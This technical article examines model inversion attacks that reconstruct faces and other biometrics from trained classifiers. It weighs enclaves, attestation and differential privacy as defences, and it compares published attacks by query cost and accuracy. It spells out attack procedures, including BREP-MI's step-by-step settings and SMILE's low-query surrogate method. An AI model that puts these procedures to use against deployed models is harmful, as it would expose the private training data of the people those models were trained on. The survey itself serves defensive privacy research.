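# Trusted execution environments as a limit on model inversion: controlling, monitoring and adding noise to queries

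## What is model inversion, and what is a trusted execution environment?

Model inversion attacks use access to a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct private training data, or a typical example of one class or person in it. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter the code and data inside. An enclave is relevant to model inversion because it can hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and force every query through code that checks who is asking, counts the queries, filters them and changes the answers.

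A company might train a face-recognition model on private photographs of its staff and offer the model through an interface. A door camera or a program on a laptop sends in a photograph, and the model returns a confidence vector, a list of probabilities with one entry per employee. The training photographs never leave the company. An attacker who wants to know what one employee, Anna, looks like can still try to run the model in reverse by searching for the picture that it would most confidently label "Anna". *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) describes a version of this case in which the company installs the model on every laptop and the threat is that a laptop is stolen.

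Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, write the reversed search as a minimisation:

x̂ = arg min over x of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · R(x) ]

Here f is the model, y is the answer the attacker wants (Anna's name) and x is a candidate picture. The loss L shrinks as the model's answer for x gets closer to y. The term R penalises pictures that do not look like real faces, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Without R, the search can end in coloured static that scores highly for "Anna". Many recent attacks therefore search only among the outputs of a generator, a second network that has learned what faces look like from public photographs.

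Model inversion is older than these generators. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) begins its history with Fredrikson and colleagues' work in pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect a patient's response to drugs. They inferred patients' genetic attributes from a trained model and some side information. Their next paper used a classifier's confidence scores to recover recognisable faces.

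Liu and Zhu also distinguish two results that are both called inversion. An attacker may recover a representative image, such as a face that is recognisably Anna's but matches none of her photographs, or may reconstruct one specific input as exactly as possible. Generator-based attacks mostly aim at the representative image. Researchers therefore like to test them on face models, where each class is a person and a typical image identifies someone, unlike a typical image from the class "dog".

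Model inversion also works on palmprints. Liu and Zhu attacked a palmprint classifier using only its confidence scores and succeeded in 54% of cases. They counted an attack as successful only when both the attacked model and an independent classifier recognised the intended person, because an image can fool the attacked model without resembling anyone. The usual measure in this field is attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the intended person.

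### Why a trained model leaks its training data

A face classifier is useful only if it has learned how Anna differs from her colleagues, and the attacker wants that same information. *The Secret Revealer*, an early paper on attacks with generators, gives a proof that a model's predictive power and its vulnerability to inversion are "two sides of the same coin". *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes how the information leaks at query time. The model's answers shift when the input changes slightly, so an attacker who alters a picture a little and watches the confidence rise or fall learns how to alter it next.

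In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) dispute the idea that models leak training data because they memorise it. They ran white-box tests on face models, where the attacker could see the weights. In one test they shuffled the names on the training photographs, so that a network could fit them only by rote. The network fitted 99.6% of the training set, but the attack failed. Its reconstructions were at a distance of 1.249 from the real photographs, compared with 0.768 for a normally trained model, as measured by a separate face-recognition network (larger means less alike). In another test they deleted more than 97% of the pixels of every training image, and the attack worked about as well as before.

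A network that has learned the wrong names has no link between Anna's name and Anna's face to expose. The shuffled-name test therefore shows that memorisation alone is not enough for this kind of attack, but it leaves open whether memorisation makes an ordinary model leak more.

Their own explanation has more direct support. Image networks classify partly by features that people can see and that survive small changes to the picture, such as the line of a jaw, and partly by faint patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people. Torp and colleagues trained a standard image network to rely more on the faint patterns. Attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%, but the model became easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input.

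Even that 6.5% is provisional. In later work, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026), the same three researchers tested simple adaptations of the attacks. On FaceScrub, a standard collection of celebrity photographs, they measured 1.16 to 6.59 times as much leakage as standard tests had shown. The corrections were largest for the defences with the strongest reported privacy, so a low reconstruction rate sometimes means only that the attack got stuck.

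### Related attacks, and how much the attacker sees

Model inversion has close relatives, and a defence that works against one of them may do little against another.

Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has a photograph of Anna and wants to know whether the company trained on it. For a staff model, learning this is nearly the same as learning that she works there. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives a worse case, in which a classifier is trained on health records and a person's presence in the training set reveals something about their health. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022), in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, still rank membership inference as the mildest of the privacy attacks, since the attacker learns only a yes or a no.

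Model stealing targets the model instead of the data. The attacker queries the model and trains a copy, called a surrogate model, on its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, traced the problem to the conflict between keeping a model confidential and selling access to it by the query. Stealing matters for inversion because the surrogate is on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can inspect its weights and query it without limit. Wang and Luan count inversion among the attacks that a stolen copy makes possible.

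In training-data extraction, an attacker prompts a generative model, such as a language or image model, until it reproduces a passage or picture it memorised in training. The company's classifier returns only names and probabilities, so this attack does not work on it.

Terms vary between papers. "MIA" means model inversion attack in Liu and Zhu but membership inference attack in De Cristofaro. "Model extraction" is another name for model stealing.

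The difficulty of inversion depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute which way to change every pixel at once. With black-box access, the attacker sees only answers with confidence scores and has to estimate those changes from how the scores differ between queries. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the top name and has to search for images where a small change flips it. Researchers have demonstrated inversion at all three levels, though the number of queries varies widely.

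Withholding the scores helps against some attacks. Schlögl and Böhme cite a membership inference experiment in which the attacker's accuracy fell from 92% to 66% once the model returned only the label. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiment did not directly measure inversion.

### How an enclave works

An operating system can ordinarily read the memory of every program it runs, and whoever administers the machine controls the operating system. A company that installs its model on a laptop therefore gives the weights to whoever holds the laptop. With an enclave, the company no longer has to trust the operating system or the administrator. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes the protection as isolation plus protected memory. Outside software cannot read or write the enclave's contents and can call it only through defined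 entry points, and the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and guards it against tampering.

The enclave's memory is volatile, so any data it needs to keep must be stored on the ordinary disk, where the machine's owner can reach it. Sealing encrypts the data before it is stored there. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) explains how sealing works in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early and much-studied design. Each processor holds a root key, from which it derives a seal key specific to the enclave's identity. The same enclave on the same machine can always recover its key, and no other enclave can derive it. In *SafeKeeper* (2017), a system for protecting web passwords, that identity is the code measurement, a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the exact code the processor loaded.

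Sealing helps enforce query limits. If the laptop's owner edits the enclave's code to raise a limit from a thousand queries to a million, the fingerprint changes, the processor derives a different key, and the sealed weights stay unreadable. However, sealing does not guarantee that the data is current. The owner can carry out a rollback attack by giving the enclave an old sealed file with an old query count in it. Hanzlik and colleagues suggest hardware counters and distributed protocols as remedies.

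Attestation solves a different problem: how the company can know, from a distance, that the right code is running before it sends the weights. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) lays out the SGX procedure, and Schlögl and Böhme add the release of the model. Put together for the company and one laptop, it runs like this:

1. The company sends the laptop a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
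2. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private one inside, and produces a report with its code measurement, the public key and the nonce. The processor authenticates the report with a key that only enclaves on that machine can obtain.
3. The quoting enclave, a special enclave that Intel supplies, checks the report and signs it with the processor's attestation key, which no other software can use. The signed report is called a quote.
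4. The company checks the signature with the help of the manufacturer, compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the code it built itself, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. If everything matches, the company encrypts the weights, or a key that unlocks them, with the enclave's public key and sends them over. The laptop's operating system carries the message and cannot open it. The enclave decrypts the weights and seals them for later use.

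Duddu and He condense the signature to one line:

σ = Sign_sk( Hash(code), nonce )

where sk is the secret attestation key in the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can verify σ. The nonce is there because the laptop's owner could otherwise record a quote from an honest run and replay it after swapping the code.

A valid quote identifies the code that is running but doesn't show that the code is correct. If the company's query counter has a bug, the quote will confirm only that the buggy counter is running. The guarantees also depend on the manufacturer. Duddu and He assume that any attestation under Intel's or Nvidia's key is genuine, and they exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or memory-access patterns. Hanzlik and colleagues built their prototype on SGX but warned that a recent attack had made that generation of SGX unfit for use.

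### Enclaves on devices, in clouds and on graphics processors

SGX isolates part of a single program. This suits a customer's device, but protected memory is limited. Hanzlik and colleagues had 128 MB, of which the application could use about 90 MB. Schlögl and Böhme assumed slightly more, enough for about 31 million parameters, but an image network they used has 41 million.

Their solution was to load the parameters in pieces and split the model. In the face example, the early layers come from a public, pre-trained network that the company leaves unchanged, so they contain nothing about the staff and can run outside the enclave at full speed. Only the last layers, which the company trained on employees' photographs, run inside it.

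A confidential virtual machine runs the guest operating system, its libraries and the model in protected memory. The hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one server, stays outside the boundary. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV work this way. A company can move existing software in with little rewriting, but this puts far more code inside the boundary, and a flaw in any of it could let an intruder in.

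Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and an unprotected GPU would hold the weights unencrypted. The GPU therefore has to be inside the boundary, with its own attestation and an encrypted link to the virtual machine. Duddu and He list TDX as supporting GPUs and name Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services as providers of these capabilities.

### Who attacks whom

An enclave's usefulness depends on where the model runs, and the fair baseline is an ordinary server that checks passwords and counts queries.

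When a model runs in an enclave on the customer's machine, the attacker is the customer, or a thief with the customer's laptop, and controls everything outside the enclave, including the disk. Without the enclave, the attacker would have white-box access and unlimited queries, but the enclave restricts them to black-box access. Hanzlik and colleagues formalize this as model secrecy, which means that anything a customer can do against the local enclave, the same customer could do against a server's interface.

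The enclave makes offline use about as safe as using a server, but no safer. The customer also benefits because photographs submitted for recognition never leave the device. The weak point is query counting, since Schlögl and Böhme note that the company can't count offline queries unless it adds a monotonic counter (one that only goes up), a ledger or online sign-off. Hanzlik and colleagues built defences into their enclave against model stealing, membership inference and the reverse engineering of a model's design, but not against inversion.

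A model on a rented cloud faces two main kinds of attacker. Users of the interface can send queries and read the answers. The cloud's operator, or an intruder with the operator's privileges, could copy the weights out of memory and then invert the model at leisure. An ordinary access-controlled server has no defence against this second attacker, because its access control is software on the operator's machine. An enclave adds the most protection here, because the company releases the key to the weights only after attestation and the operator sees only encrypted memory. By itself, the enclave adds no protection against users of the interface.

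Enclaves are hardest to justify on the provider's own server, because the company already holds the photographs and the weights and can count queries with ordinary software. An enclave there still protects against a rogue administrator or an intruder who gains control of the operating system.

Trusted execution environments also let outsiders check what code is running. In Duddu and He's setting, parties who trust neither the server nor one another use attestation to verify that the expected code runs unmodified. Anna or a regulator could likewise confirm that the code answering queries includes the query limit the company advertises. But an attestation quote covers only the copy of the model it describes, and the company may have another copy of the weights on an ordinary machine.

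### Differential privacy

In each of these deployments someone can still put queries to the model and read the answers, and isolation changes nothing about what the answers contain. Code in the enclave can add noise to them. Differential privacy is the standard way to state how much such noise, or noise added during training, protects. In De Cristofaro's formulation, a randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

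Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy means that any output would have been almost as likely if any one record had been missing. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much the probability can change, to a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which is almost no guarantee. The parameter δ allows small exceptions to this limit. Each additional answer uses up more of the budget.

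The definition protects individual records, which leaves two gaps in its protection against inversion. First, De Cristofaro points out that if training uncovers a strong link between visible traits and a genetic disease, anyone can apply that link to a stranger who was never in the data, and limiting the influence of single records does not prevent this. Second, if the company trained on a hundred photographs of Anna, a guarantee that counts each photograph as a separate record protects each photograph far better than it protects her face.

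## How does an attacker reconstruct training data from answers alone, and how many queries does it take?

Someone who can send pictures to the company's face model and read the probabilities it returns can start to reconstruct Anna's face. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked two kinds of model that return confidence scores. One was a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, trained on a lifestyle survey. From its scores they could estimate whether a respondent had admitted to cheating on their partner. The other was a face classifier, from which they recovered recognisable faces using only a person's name and access to the model. They also tried rounding the scores as a countermeasure.

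The attacker alters a picture and keeps the changes that raise Anna's score. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values, so testing each one separately to find the best direction for a single step takes more than 12,000 queries. An attacker with the weights gets the same information, called the gradient, from one calculation.

That difference probably explains why later descriptions of the 2015 face attack disagree. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) classes it as white-box because it uses gradients, while *Robust Privacy* describes it as a black-box attack on confidence values. An attacker can compute gradients from the model's weights or estimate them by querying the model for scores.

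The method did not carry over well to deep networks. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* that the reconstructed faces were blurry and contained little private information. *The Secret Revealer* describes earlier attempts on neural networks, even simple ones, as unconvincing. Most arrangements of 12,288 values are not faces, so the search easily ends on an image that scores highly but looks like static.

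### Searching a face generator instead of pixels

Modern attacks search a generator's input. The generator G takes a short list of numbers z (often 512 of them) and turns it into a picture of a face. The attacker looks for the list that produces the most Anna-like face:

z* = arg min over z of [ L(f(G(z)), y) + λ · R(z) ], and then x̂ = G(z*)

This is the minimisation from the previous section with G(z) in place of the picture x. The penalty R now only has to keep z in the range where the generator produces natural faces.

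To run this search, the attacker must know that the model recognises faces and have a generator trained on public photographs, but doesn't need a photograph of Anna. Kahla and colleagues trained their generator only on photographs of people outside the target model's training data, so x̂ is a synthetic face that the attacker has adjusted, using the model's answers, until the model classifies it as Anna.

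An attacker who has the weights can follow the gradient back through the classifier and the generator. The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) does this with an off-the-shelf generator and has become the usual white-box baseline. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, count 5,000 model evaluations for choosing its starting points, then 14,000 per person for the search and 5,000 for picking the final image. An attacker with the weights needs only computing time to run these evaluations.

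An attacker without the weights needs a search method that works from scores alone. The black-box version of an attack called Mirror uses a genetic algorithm. It scores a population of faces, keeps those the model gives the highest probability of being Anna, and mixes and mutates their z values to make the next generation. RLBMI uses reinforcement learning. A program proposes moves through the generator's input space, receives a reward when the model's answers improve, and learns which moves lead to rewards.

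By Li and colleagues' count, the RLBMI search takes 80,000 queries per person, and Mirror takes 100,000 queries once, plus 20,000 for each person. A commercial face-recognition service charges about a tenth of a cent per call, so 100,000 queries would cost around $100.

### BREP-MI: reconstruction from labels alone

If the company removes the scores and returns only a name, the attacker can no longer watch a score rise or fall, and almost every small change to a picture leaves the name the same. Kahla and colleagues got around this with an attack called BREP-MI (Boundary-Repelling Model Inversion). They reasoned that a picture is more typical of Anna the further it lies from the boundary where the model's answer changes to someone else, and an attacker can locate that boundary from the names alone.

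The attack runs as follows, with the settings that Kahla and colleagues used:

1. Draw random faces from the generator until the model labels one of them "Anna". This first face usually looks little like her.
2. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius 2 around the face's z. Turn each point into a picture and ask the model for its label.
3. If some of the 32 come back with other names, average the directions in which those points lie and move z the opposite way. If the new face is no longer labelled "Anna", undo the move and draw a fresh set of points.
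4. If all 32 come back as "Anna", save the current z, multiply the radius by 1.3 and return to step 2 with the larger sphere.
5. Stop after 1,000 rounds at one radius without a full set of 32. Output the z with the largest sphere.

Step 3 uses this estimate of the direction:

M̂(z, R) = (1/N) · Σ Φ(z + R·uₙ) · uₙ

Here N is the number of points (32), each uₙ is a random direction, and R is the sphere's radius. Φ is 0 when the model labels the point "Anna" and −1 when it does not. Points labeled "Anna" therefore contribute nothing, and every other point moves z away from itself. If ten of the 32 points are labeled as other people and most of those ten have a wider jaw, the next face will have a narrower one.

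Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, this estimate aligns more closely with the true gradient as the radius grows. For a network with curved boundaries, the error eventually starts to grow again. They found the same pattern with a face model trained on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. At radius 2, 23% of the reconstructions passed the separate classifier. This rose to 72% at radius 7.43 and 80% at 12.55, though the attack reached 12.55 for only 71% of the people. At 16.31 it fell to 70%. The attacker has no independent classifier that can recognize Anna, so they can't tell where the success rate peaks and have to settle for the largest sphere.

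BREP-MI reached an attack accuracy of 75.67% on CelebA, against 82.00% for KED-MI, the strongest white-box attack Kahla and colleagues tested. It was more accurate than KED-MI on PubFig83, a smaller set of public figures (66% against 62%), but less accurate on FaceScrub (36% against 48%). The choice of the first face mattered little, since the accuracies of three CelebA runs with different random starts were within a percentage point of one another.

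They also ran an older attack that sees the scores, and it reached only 1.67% on CelebA. That attack trains a network to turn score vectors back into pictures, then feeds it a vector with 100% for Anna. The poor result is stronger evidence against this technique than against the value of scores to an attacker.

A good picture took between 10,000 and 16,000 queries, which agrees with the reported round counts. The average search needed 336 rounds to reach radius 7.43 and 503 to reach 9.65, or about 10,800 and 16,100 queries at 32 queries a round. A full run takes more queries because the search stops only after 1,000 unsuccessful rounds, which add at least 32,000 queries. When Liu and Zhu ran BREP-MI in 2026, they allowed 100,000 queries per person, not counting those used to find a starting face. The range of 10,000 to 16,000 seems to be when a good face first appears, though an attacker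 would not recognise it at the time.

### SMILE: a surrogate from 2,500 answers

When a model returns scores, each answer contains a probability for every person the model was trained to recognize. An attacker who looks only at the target's probability ignores nearly all of this information. Li and colleagues designed their attack, SMILE, to use the rest.

The attacker first generates 2,500 faces, sends them to the target and keeps the full score vectors. The attacker then uses these to train a surrogate model, starting from a public face-recognition network trained on other people and retraining only its last two layers. Retraining the whole network on so few examples made it worse. In one test, the surrogate's accuracy on real photographs fell from 2.6% to 0.4%.

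The generated faces also cluster on a minority of people. One target network recognised 8,631 people, and 88% of them were not the top answer for any of the 2,500 faces. With 20,000 faces the share was still 66%, so more queries improve coverage only slowly.

Li and colleagues dealt with this partly by reweighting. They count how often each person appears among the ten highest scores in any answer, and weight each training example by its top-scoring person c:

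weight(c) = (1 − β) / (1 − β^(count(c) + 1)), with β = 0.9

An example gets a weight of 0.53 if its top person appears in only one top-ten list, and the weight falls close to 0.1 if that person appears constantly. They also train three versions of the last layers together, using a loss term that favors differences between them, and average their answers.

The surrogate is still inaccurate, but it only has to give the attacker a good starting point. For the 8,631-person network, it identified the right person in 8.9% of real photographs, up from 2.6% with ordinary training. Li and colleagues run a white-box attack on the surrogate, which requires no queries to the real model, and get a face that the surrogate classifies as Anna. They then refine this face with about 1,000 queries to the real model, using a standard optimiser that needs only scores. The paper's query table lists 1,000 queries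 for this last step, which matches an experiment that doubled the number to 2,000, although one sentence in the paper gives 2,500.

| Attack | Answers used | One-off queries | Queries per person | Total for 1 person | Total for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, black-box version | scores | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 1.1 million |
| RLBMI | scores | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 4 million |
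| SMILE | scores | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 52,500 |
| BREP-MI | labels | 0 | 10,000–16,000 | 10,000–16,000 | 500,000–800,000 |

The figures in the first three rows come from Li and colleagues. The BREP-MI row uses Kahla and colleagues' range, multiplied by 50 for the last column, and excludes the queries used to find a starting face. SMILE needs 4.4% of RLBMI's queries for one person and 1.3% for fifty, because it uses the same surrogate for everyone. A company that based its query limit on the 2023-era attacks would have set it far too high to stop SMILE.

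### How good are the cheap reconstructions?

Li and colleagues ran PPA, RLBMI and SMILE against the same ready-made face models. The table gives attack accuracy to the nearest percent for generators trained on CelebA and on FFHQ, a more varied set of faces. The range for SMILE covers the different surrogate networks they tried.

| Target model (people it knows) | Generator | PPA, white-box | RLBMI | SMILE |
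|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (8,631) | CelebA | 100% | 43% | 39–44% |
| ResNet-50 (8,631) | FFHQ | 98% | 63% | 69–74% |
| InceptionV1 (8,631) | CelebA | 94% | 41% | 42–50% |
| InceptionV1 (8,631) | FFHQ | 100% | 71% | 80–90% |
| VGG16 (2,622) | CelebA | 98% | 71% | 70–72% |
| VGG16 (2,622) | FFHQ | 100% | 67% | 73–81% |
| SphereFace (10,575) | CelebA | 57% | 0% | 39–52% |
| SphereFace (10,575) | FFHQ | 59% | 16% | 38–59% |

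SMILE roughly matches or beats RLBMI with a small fraction of the queries, and PPA is well ahead of both on most models. Li and colleagues attacked only 49 people per model, so one person changes a run's accuracy by about two percentage points. RLBMI's accuracy may also be overstated, because the separate classifier used to measure it gave high confidence to some badly distorted output on the VGG models.

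The choice of generator affects the results about as much as the choice of attack. Switching from a CelebA generator to an FFHQ one raised SMILE's best result on ResNet-50 from 44% to 74% with the same number of queries. An attacker who finds a better public face generator therefore gets better results from the same query allowance, and the company can't control that.

They also tested SMILE on two more networks, MobileNetV2 and Swin Transformer, trained with four defences against inversion. Two of these, MID and BiDO, limit how much the model's answers or its internal layers depend on the details of the input. The third, negative label smoothing, changes the training targets so that the model becomes overconfident. The fourth trains only some of the layers on the private photographs. With the CelebA generator, PPA reached between 35% and 94%, while SMILE reached only 6% to 31%. Against MID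 on MobileNetV2, PPA reached 94% and SMILE 14%.

Li and colleagues conclude that these defences hurt black-box attacks much more than white-box ones. The pattern is fairly clear, but it is harder to say how much protection each defence adds, because their defence tables include no undefended run of the same two networks. SMILE was not always the best black-box attack here. Against MID on the Swin network, it reached 6% and RLBMI reached 18%. Li and colleagues think the random noise MID adds to its answers stopped SMILE's final search from converging, and for that defence they used only the results from the surrogate.

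Smith and colleagues give a reason to distrust low attack accuracy against models trained with negative label smoothing, which suppresses the gradients that PPA follows. When they changed PPA's loss function and raised its learning rate, its accuracy against such a model on FaceScrub rose from 10.5% to 69%. They had full access to the weights, so their result doesn't carry over directly to SMILE.

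### Why the gap to white-box attacks varies so much

Kahla and colleagues found a gap of about six percentage points between attackers who see only labels and attackers with full access to the model on CelebA. Li and colleagues found a gap of more than fifty points between attackers who see scores and those with full access on ResNet-50, even though scores reveal more than labels. The two gaps are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things.

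Much of the difference depends on which white-box attack is used for comparison. Li and colleagues also ran Mirror's white-box version, which got 63% on ResNet-50 with the CelebA generator, where PPA got 100%. SMILE's gap on that model is therefore 19 points against Mirror and 56 against PPA. On InceptionV1, the gap with Mirror nearly disappears, at 51% against 50%. Kahla and colleagues took the narrow gap in their own results as a sign that white-box attacks had room to improve, and PPA's results suggest they were right. PPA had room to improve too, since adaptations by Smith and colleagues raised its accuracy from 82% to 97% against an undefended FaceScrub model.

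The number of people the model recognizes also matters. BREP-MI needs a face that the model already labels "Anna" to start. Kahla and colleagues attacked models that recognized at most 1,000 people, and random faces from the generator soon include one for each. With the 8,631-person network, Li and colleagues found no such face for more than half the people after 40,000 draws. A label-only attacker who wants one of those people has no face to start from. An attacker with scores is better off, because every answer includes a score for Anna even when someone else ranks first.

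The choice of generator is a weaker explanation. Kahla and colleagues normally trained their generator on images of other people from the target model's dataset, which helps the attacker, whereas Li and colleagues always used a different dataset. But when Kahla and colleagues switched to a different dataset, FFHQ, the gap shrank to about two points on CelebA (46% against 48%) and grew from 12 points to 21 on FaceScrub. A mismatched generator changes how well attacks work, but it doesn't consistently favour the attack that uses the model's weights.

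SMILE also used far fewer queries, around 1,000 per person against BREP-MI's 10,000 or more. In Li and colleagues' tests, its accuracy rose when they allowed more faces for the surrogate or more queries for the final search, so its smaller number of queries explains some of the gap in accuracy.

Liu and Zhu compare labels with scores more cleanly, because they ran both kinds of attack on the same models and applied their two-classifier test to both. On faces, the label-only attack BREP-MI succeeded for 52% of people and a reinforcement-learning attack on the scores for 58%. The figures were 20% and 54% for palmprints, and 66% and 91% for irises. On this evidence, the protection from hiding the scores varies with the type of biometric, from little for faces to a good deal for palmprints.

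All of these percentages also depend on which classifier scores the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues tested the same reconstructions with two versions of one classifier, one of which was trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. The two versions recognised the intended person in 43% and 90% of the pictures. Differences of a few percentage points between papers that used different classifiers therefore mean little.

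### Newer attacks, and attacks that need no particular target

In *PPO-MI*, Shou (2025) claims 79.7% on CelebA with 20,000 queries per attack, using only the model's scores and a different form of reinforcement learning. This would be a large improvement on RLBMI if it held up, but the paper's numbers conflict. Its table gives 20,000 queries, while the text gives 40,000 training episodes, and each step of the published algorithm queries the model on two images. Even at one step per episode, that would be 80,000 queries. A similar miscount may explain why Shou gives 40,000 queries for RLBMI while Li and colleagues count 80,000. The claimed saving is best left out of calculations of query limits until someone repeats the experiment.

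Some services don't return names or probabilities at all. They compare a photograph with the one on file and return a similarity score, as in a profile check on a website. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) presents an attack on this kind of service. In place of a neural generator it uses eigenfaces, an old technique that describes any face as an average face plus a weighted mixture of standard variations:

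x = x̄ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

The attacker computes the average x̄ and the variations eᵢ from public photographs, then adjusts the weights wᵢ and keeps the changes that raise the similarity to Anna. This recovers the face on file, which may not have been a training photograph, so the attack falls slightly outside model inversion as defined here. A company that runs both kinds of service would still want to count queries to both.

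Li and colleagues also tested a label-only attack for an attacker who doesn't care which person is exposed. They generated faces, sent them to the model and noted which names came up most often. Then they trained a surrogate using only the labels the model returned, and attacked the surrogate to reconstruct those people's faces, with no further queries to the real model. Attack accuracy was between 16% and 39% with 2,500 queries in total, and between 24% and 55% with 20,000, depending on the target, the generator and the surrogate.

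Such an attack needs no extra queries for each person, and it exposes some people in the training data more than others because their faces are easier for a public generator to match. Li and colleagues listed the 300 most exposed people under each of their two generators, using 2,500 faces, and found 47 names on both lists. Two random lists of 300 from the 8,631 people would share about ten. If Anna is one of the 47, an attacker may recover her face without looking for her.

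Liu and Zhu also tested another low-query, label-only method, which trains an image generator on public pictures that the target has labelled. For each person, it generates 12 candidates and keeps the one whose label is most stable under 100 small alterations. This selection takes about 1,200 queries per person, in addition to those used to label the public pictures. The method recovered few of the palmprints they tested it on. Label-only attacks with low query counts have so far either had a low success rate or left the attacker free to choose the victim.

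### Training-data extraction from generative models

A generative model answers with text or pictures, so an attacker trying to extract its training data has no score for "Anna" to increase. Wang and Luan list training-data extraction among the known attacks on diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step.

The query counts for face classifiers do not apply to this attack. Each answer from a classifier reveals a little information, and the attacker has to combine thousands of answers to reconstruct a face. A generative model can reproduce a whole memorised paragraph in one answer if the prompt happens to trigger it. The attacker's work is to find such a prompt and to distinguish real training text from invented text. An attacker who already has the opening lines of a private document can use them as the prompt and compare the continuation with what they know, which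 may take only a handful of queries.

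## What does hiding the model in an enclave achieve, and what is lost if the enclave is broken?

When the whole model runs inside an enclave, someone who steals one of the company's laptops can't copy the weights and run white-box attacks. They have to submit images and work from the model's answers, which usually gives worse reconstructions. Every query also passes through code that can count it.

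The designers of these systems claim only to keep an attacker from learning more than the model's answers reveal. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a way to run protected models on phones and laptops, and states that its goal is "not to defend against black-box attacks". The paper assumes an attacker who can send any number of inputs of any kind, and notes that black-box attacks are hard to stop because they need only a working model.

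*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) also treats a model that runs entirely inside the enclave and returns only labels as the best protection an enclave can provide. To see whether returning only labels was realistic, the researchers checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the phone. All 24 showed the user a label and kept the scores internal. A company whose customers need the scores starts with weaker protection.

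### Why designers leave part of the network outside

Running the whole network in the enclave is slow on a phone or laptop. Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times, which would lengthen a face check from 20 milliseconds to one second. Enclaves on these devices typically run on the main processor without help from the GPU, and their protected memory is often too small for the model.

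Many designers therefore keep the part they consider sensitive inside the enclave and run the rest on an unprotected GPU. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 papers on protecting models this way and excluded five, including Schlögl and Böhme's eNNclave, which they found reduced accuracy too much. They sorted the other ten into five schemes and tested one published system from each.

| Part in the enclave | System tested | Setting |
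|---|---|---|
| Layers near the output | DarkneTZ | the last layer |
| Layers near the input | Serdab | the first four layers |
| Largest weights | Magnitude | the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values |
| Layers in the middle | SOTER | a random 20% of layers, with the others multiplied by a secret number |
| Non-linear steps | ShadowNet | the steps that set negative numbers to zero, with the other layers disguised |

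They attacked each system as the device's owner could. The attacker reads the exposed layers from ordinary memory and combines them with public pre-trained networks to build a starting model. The attacker then sends the protected model inputs numbering less than 1% of the training examples, and trains the starting model on the returned labels to produce a surrogate model. For membership inference, the attacker uses the surrogate's confidence scores to judge whether a given photograph was in the training data.

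Copies stolen from the five partly shielded systems were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies stolen from a fully shielded model. Copies made with all the weights exposed were 4.24 times as accurate. For example, if a copy of the fully shielded model got 20% of its answers right, copies from the partly shielded systems would get 75% to 78% right, and a copy made with all the weights would get about 85% right. By this measure, the partial schemes lost 85% to 90% of the protection that a full enclave offered.

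Membership inference was 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate against partially shielded models as against the fully shielded model, compared with 1.36 times when the weights were exposed. Partial shielding therefore lost between 44% and 78% of the protection that full shielding gives. Zhang and colleagues call these results similar to the ones for model stealing, but partial shielding did somewhat better here. The ratios are small because guessing is right half the time. If the attack on the fully shielded model did no better than guessing, a ratio of 1.36 would mean an accuracy of 68%.

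The five systems share a weakness because the company chooses which part of the network to hide only after training a public network on photographs of its staff. By then, the private training may have altered any layer, and the attacker can download the same public network to fill in the hidden part. Hiding more layers helps, but the amount that has to be hidden varied with the model and the dataset. Zhang and colleagues found no setting that worked for all of them, and searching for one by trial would take too much computation to repeat for every model.

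### TEESlice

The proposed remedy, TEESlice, decides before training which parts of the model go in the enclave. A public network runs outside it, unchanged from its published release. The company adds small private pieces, called slices, trains only those on its own photographs, and runs them in the enclave. The slices start out large so that the model is accurate enough, and pruning then removes as many as it can without letting accuracy fall below a set level. The weights trained on the private photographs never leave the enclave.

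Model-stealing and membership inference attacks did no better against TEESlice than against a fully shielded model. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial-shielding schemes. TEESlice spreads several private pieces over the network, whereas Schlögl and Böhme's split put all the private training in the final layers.

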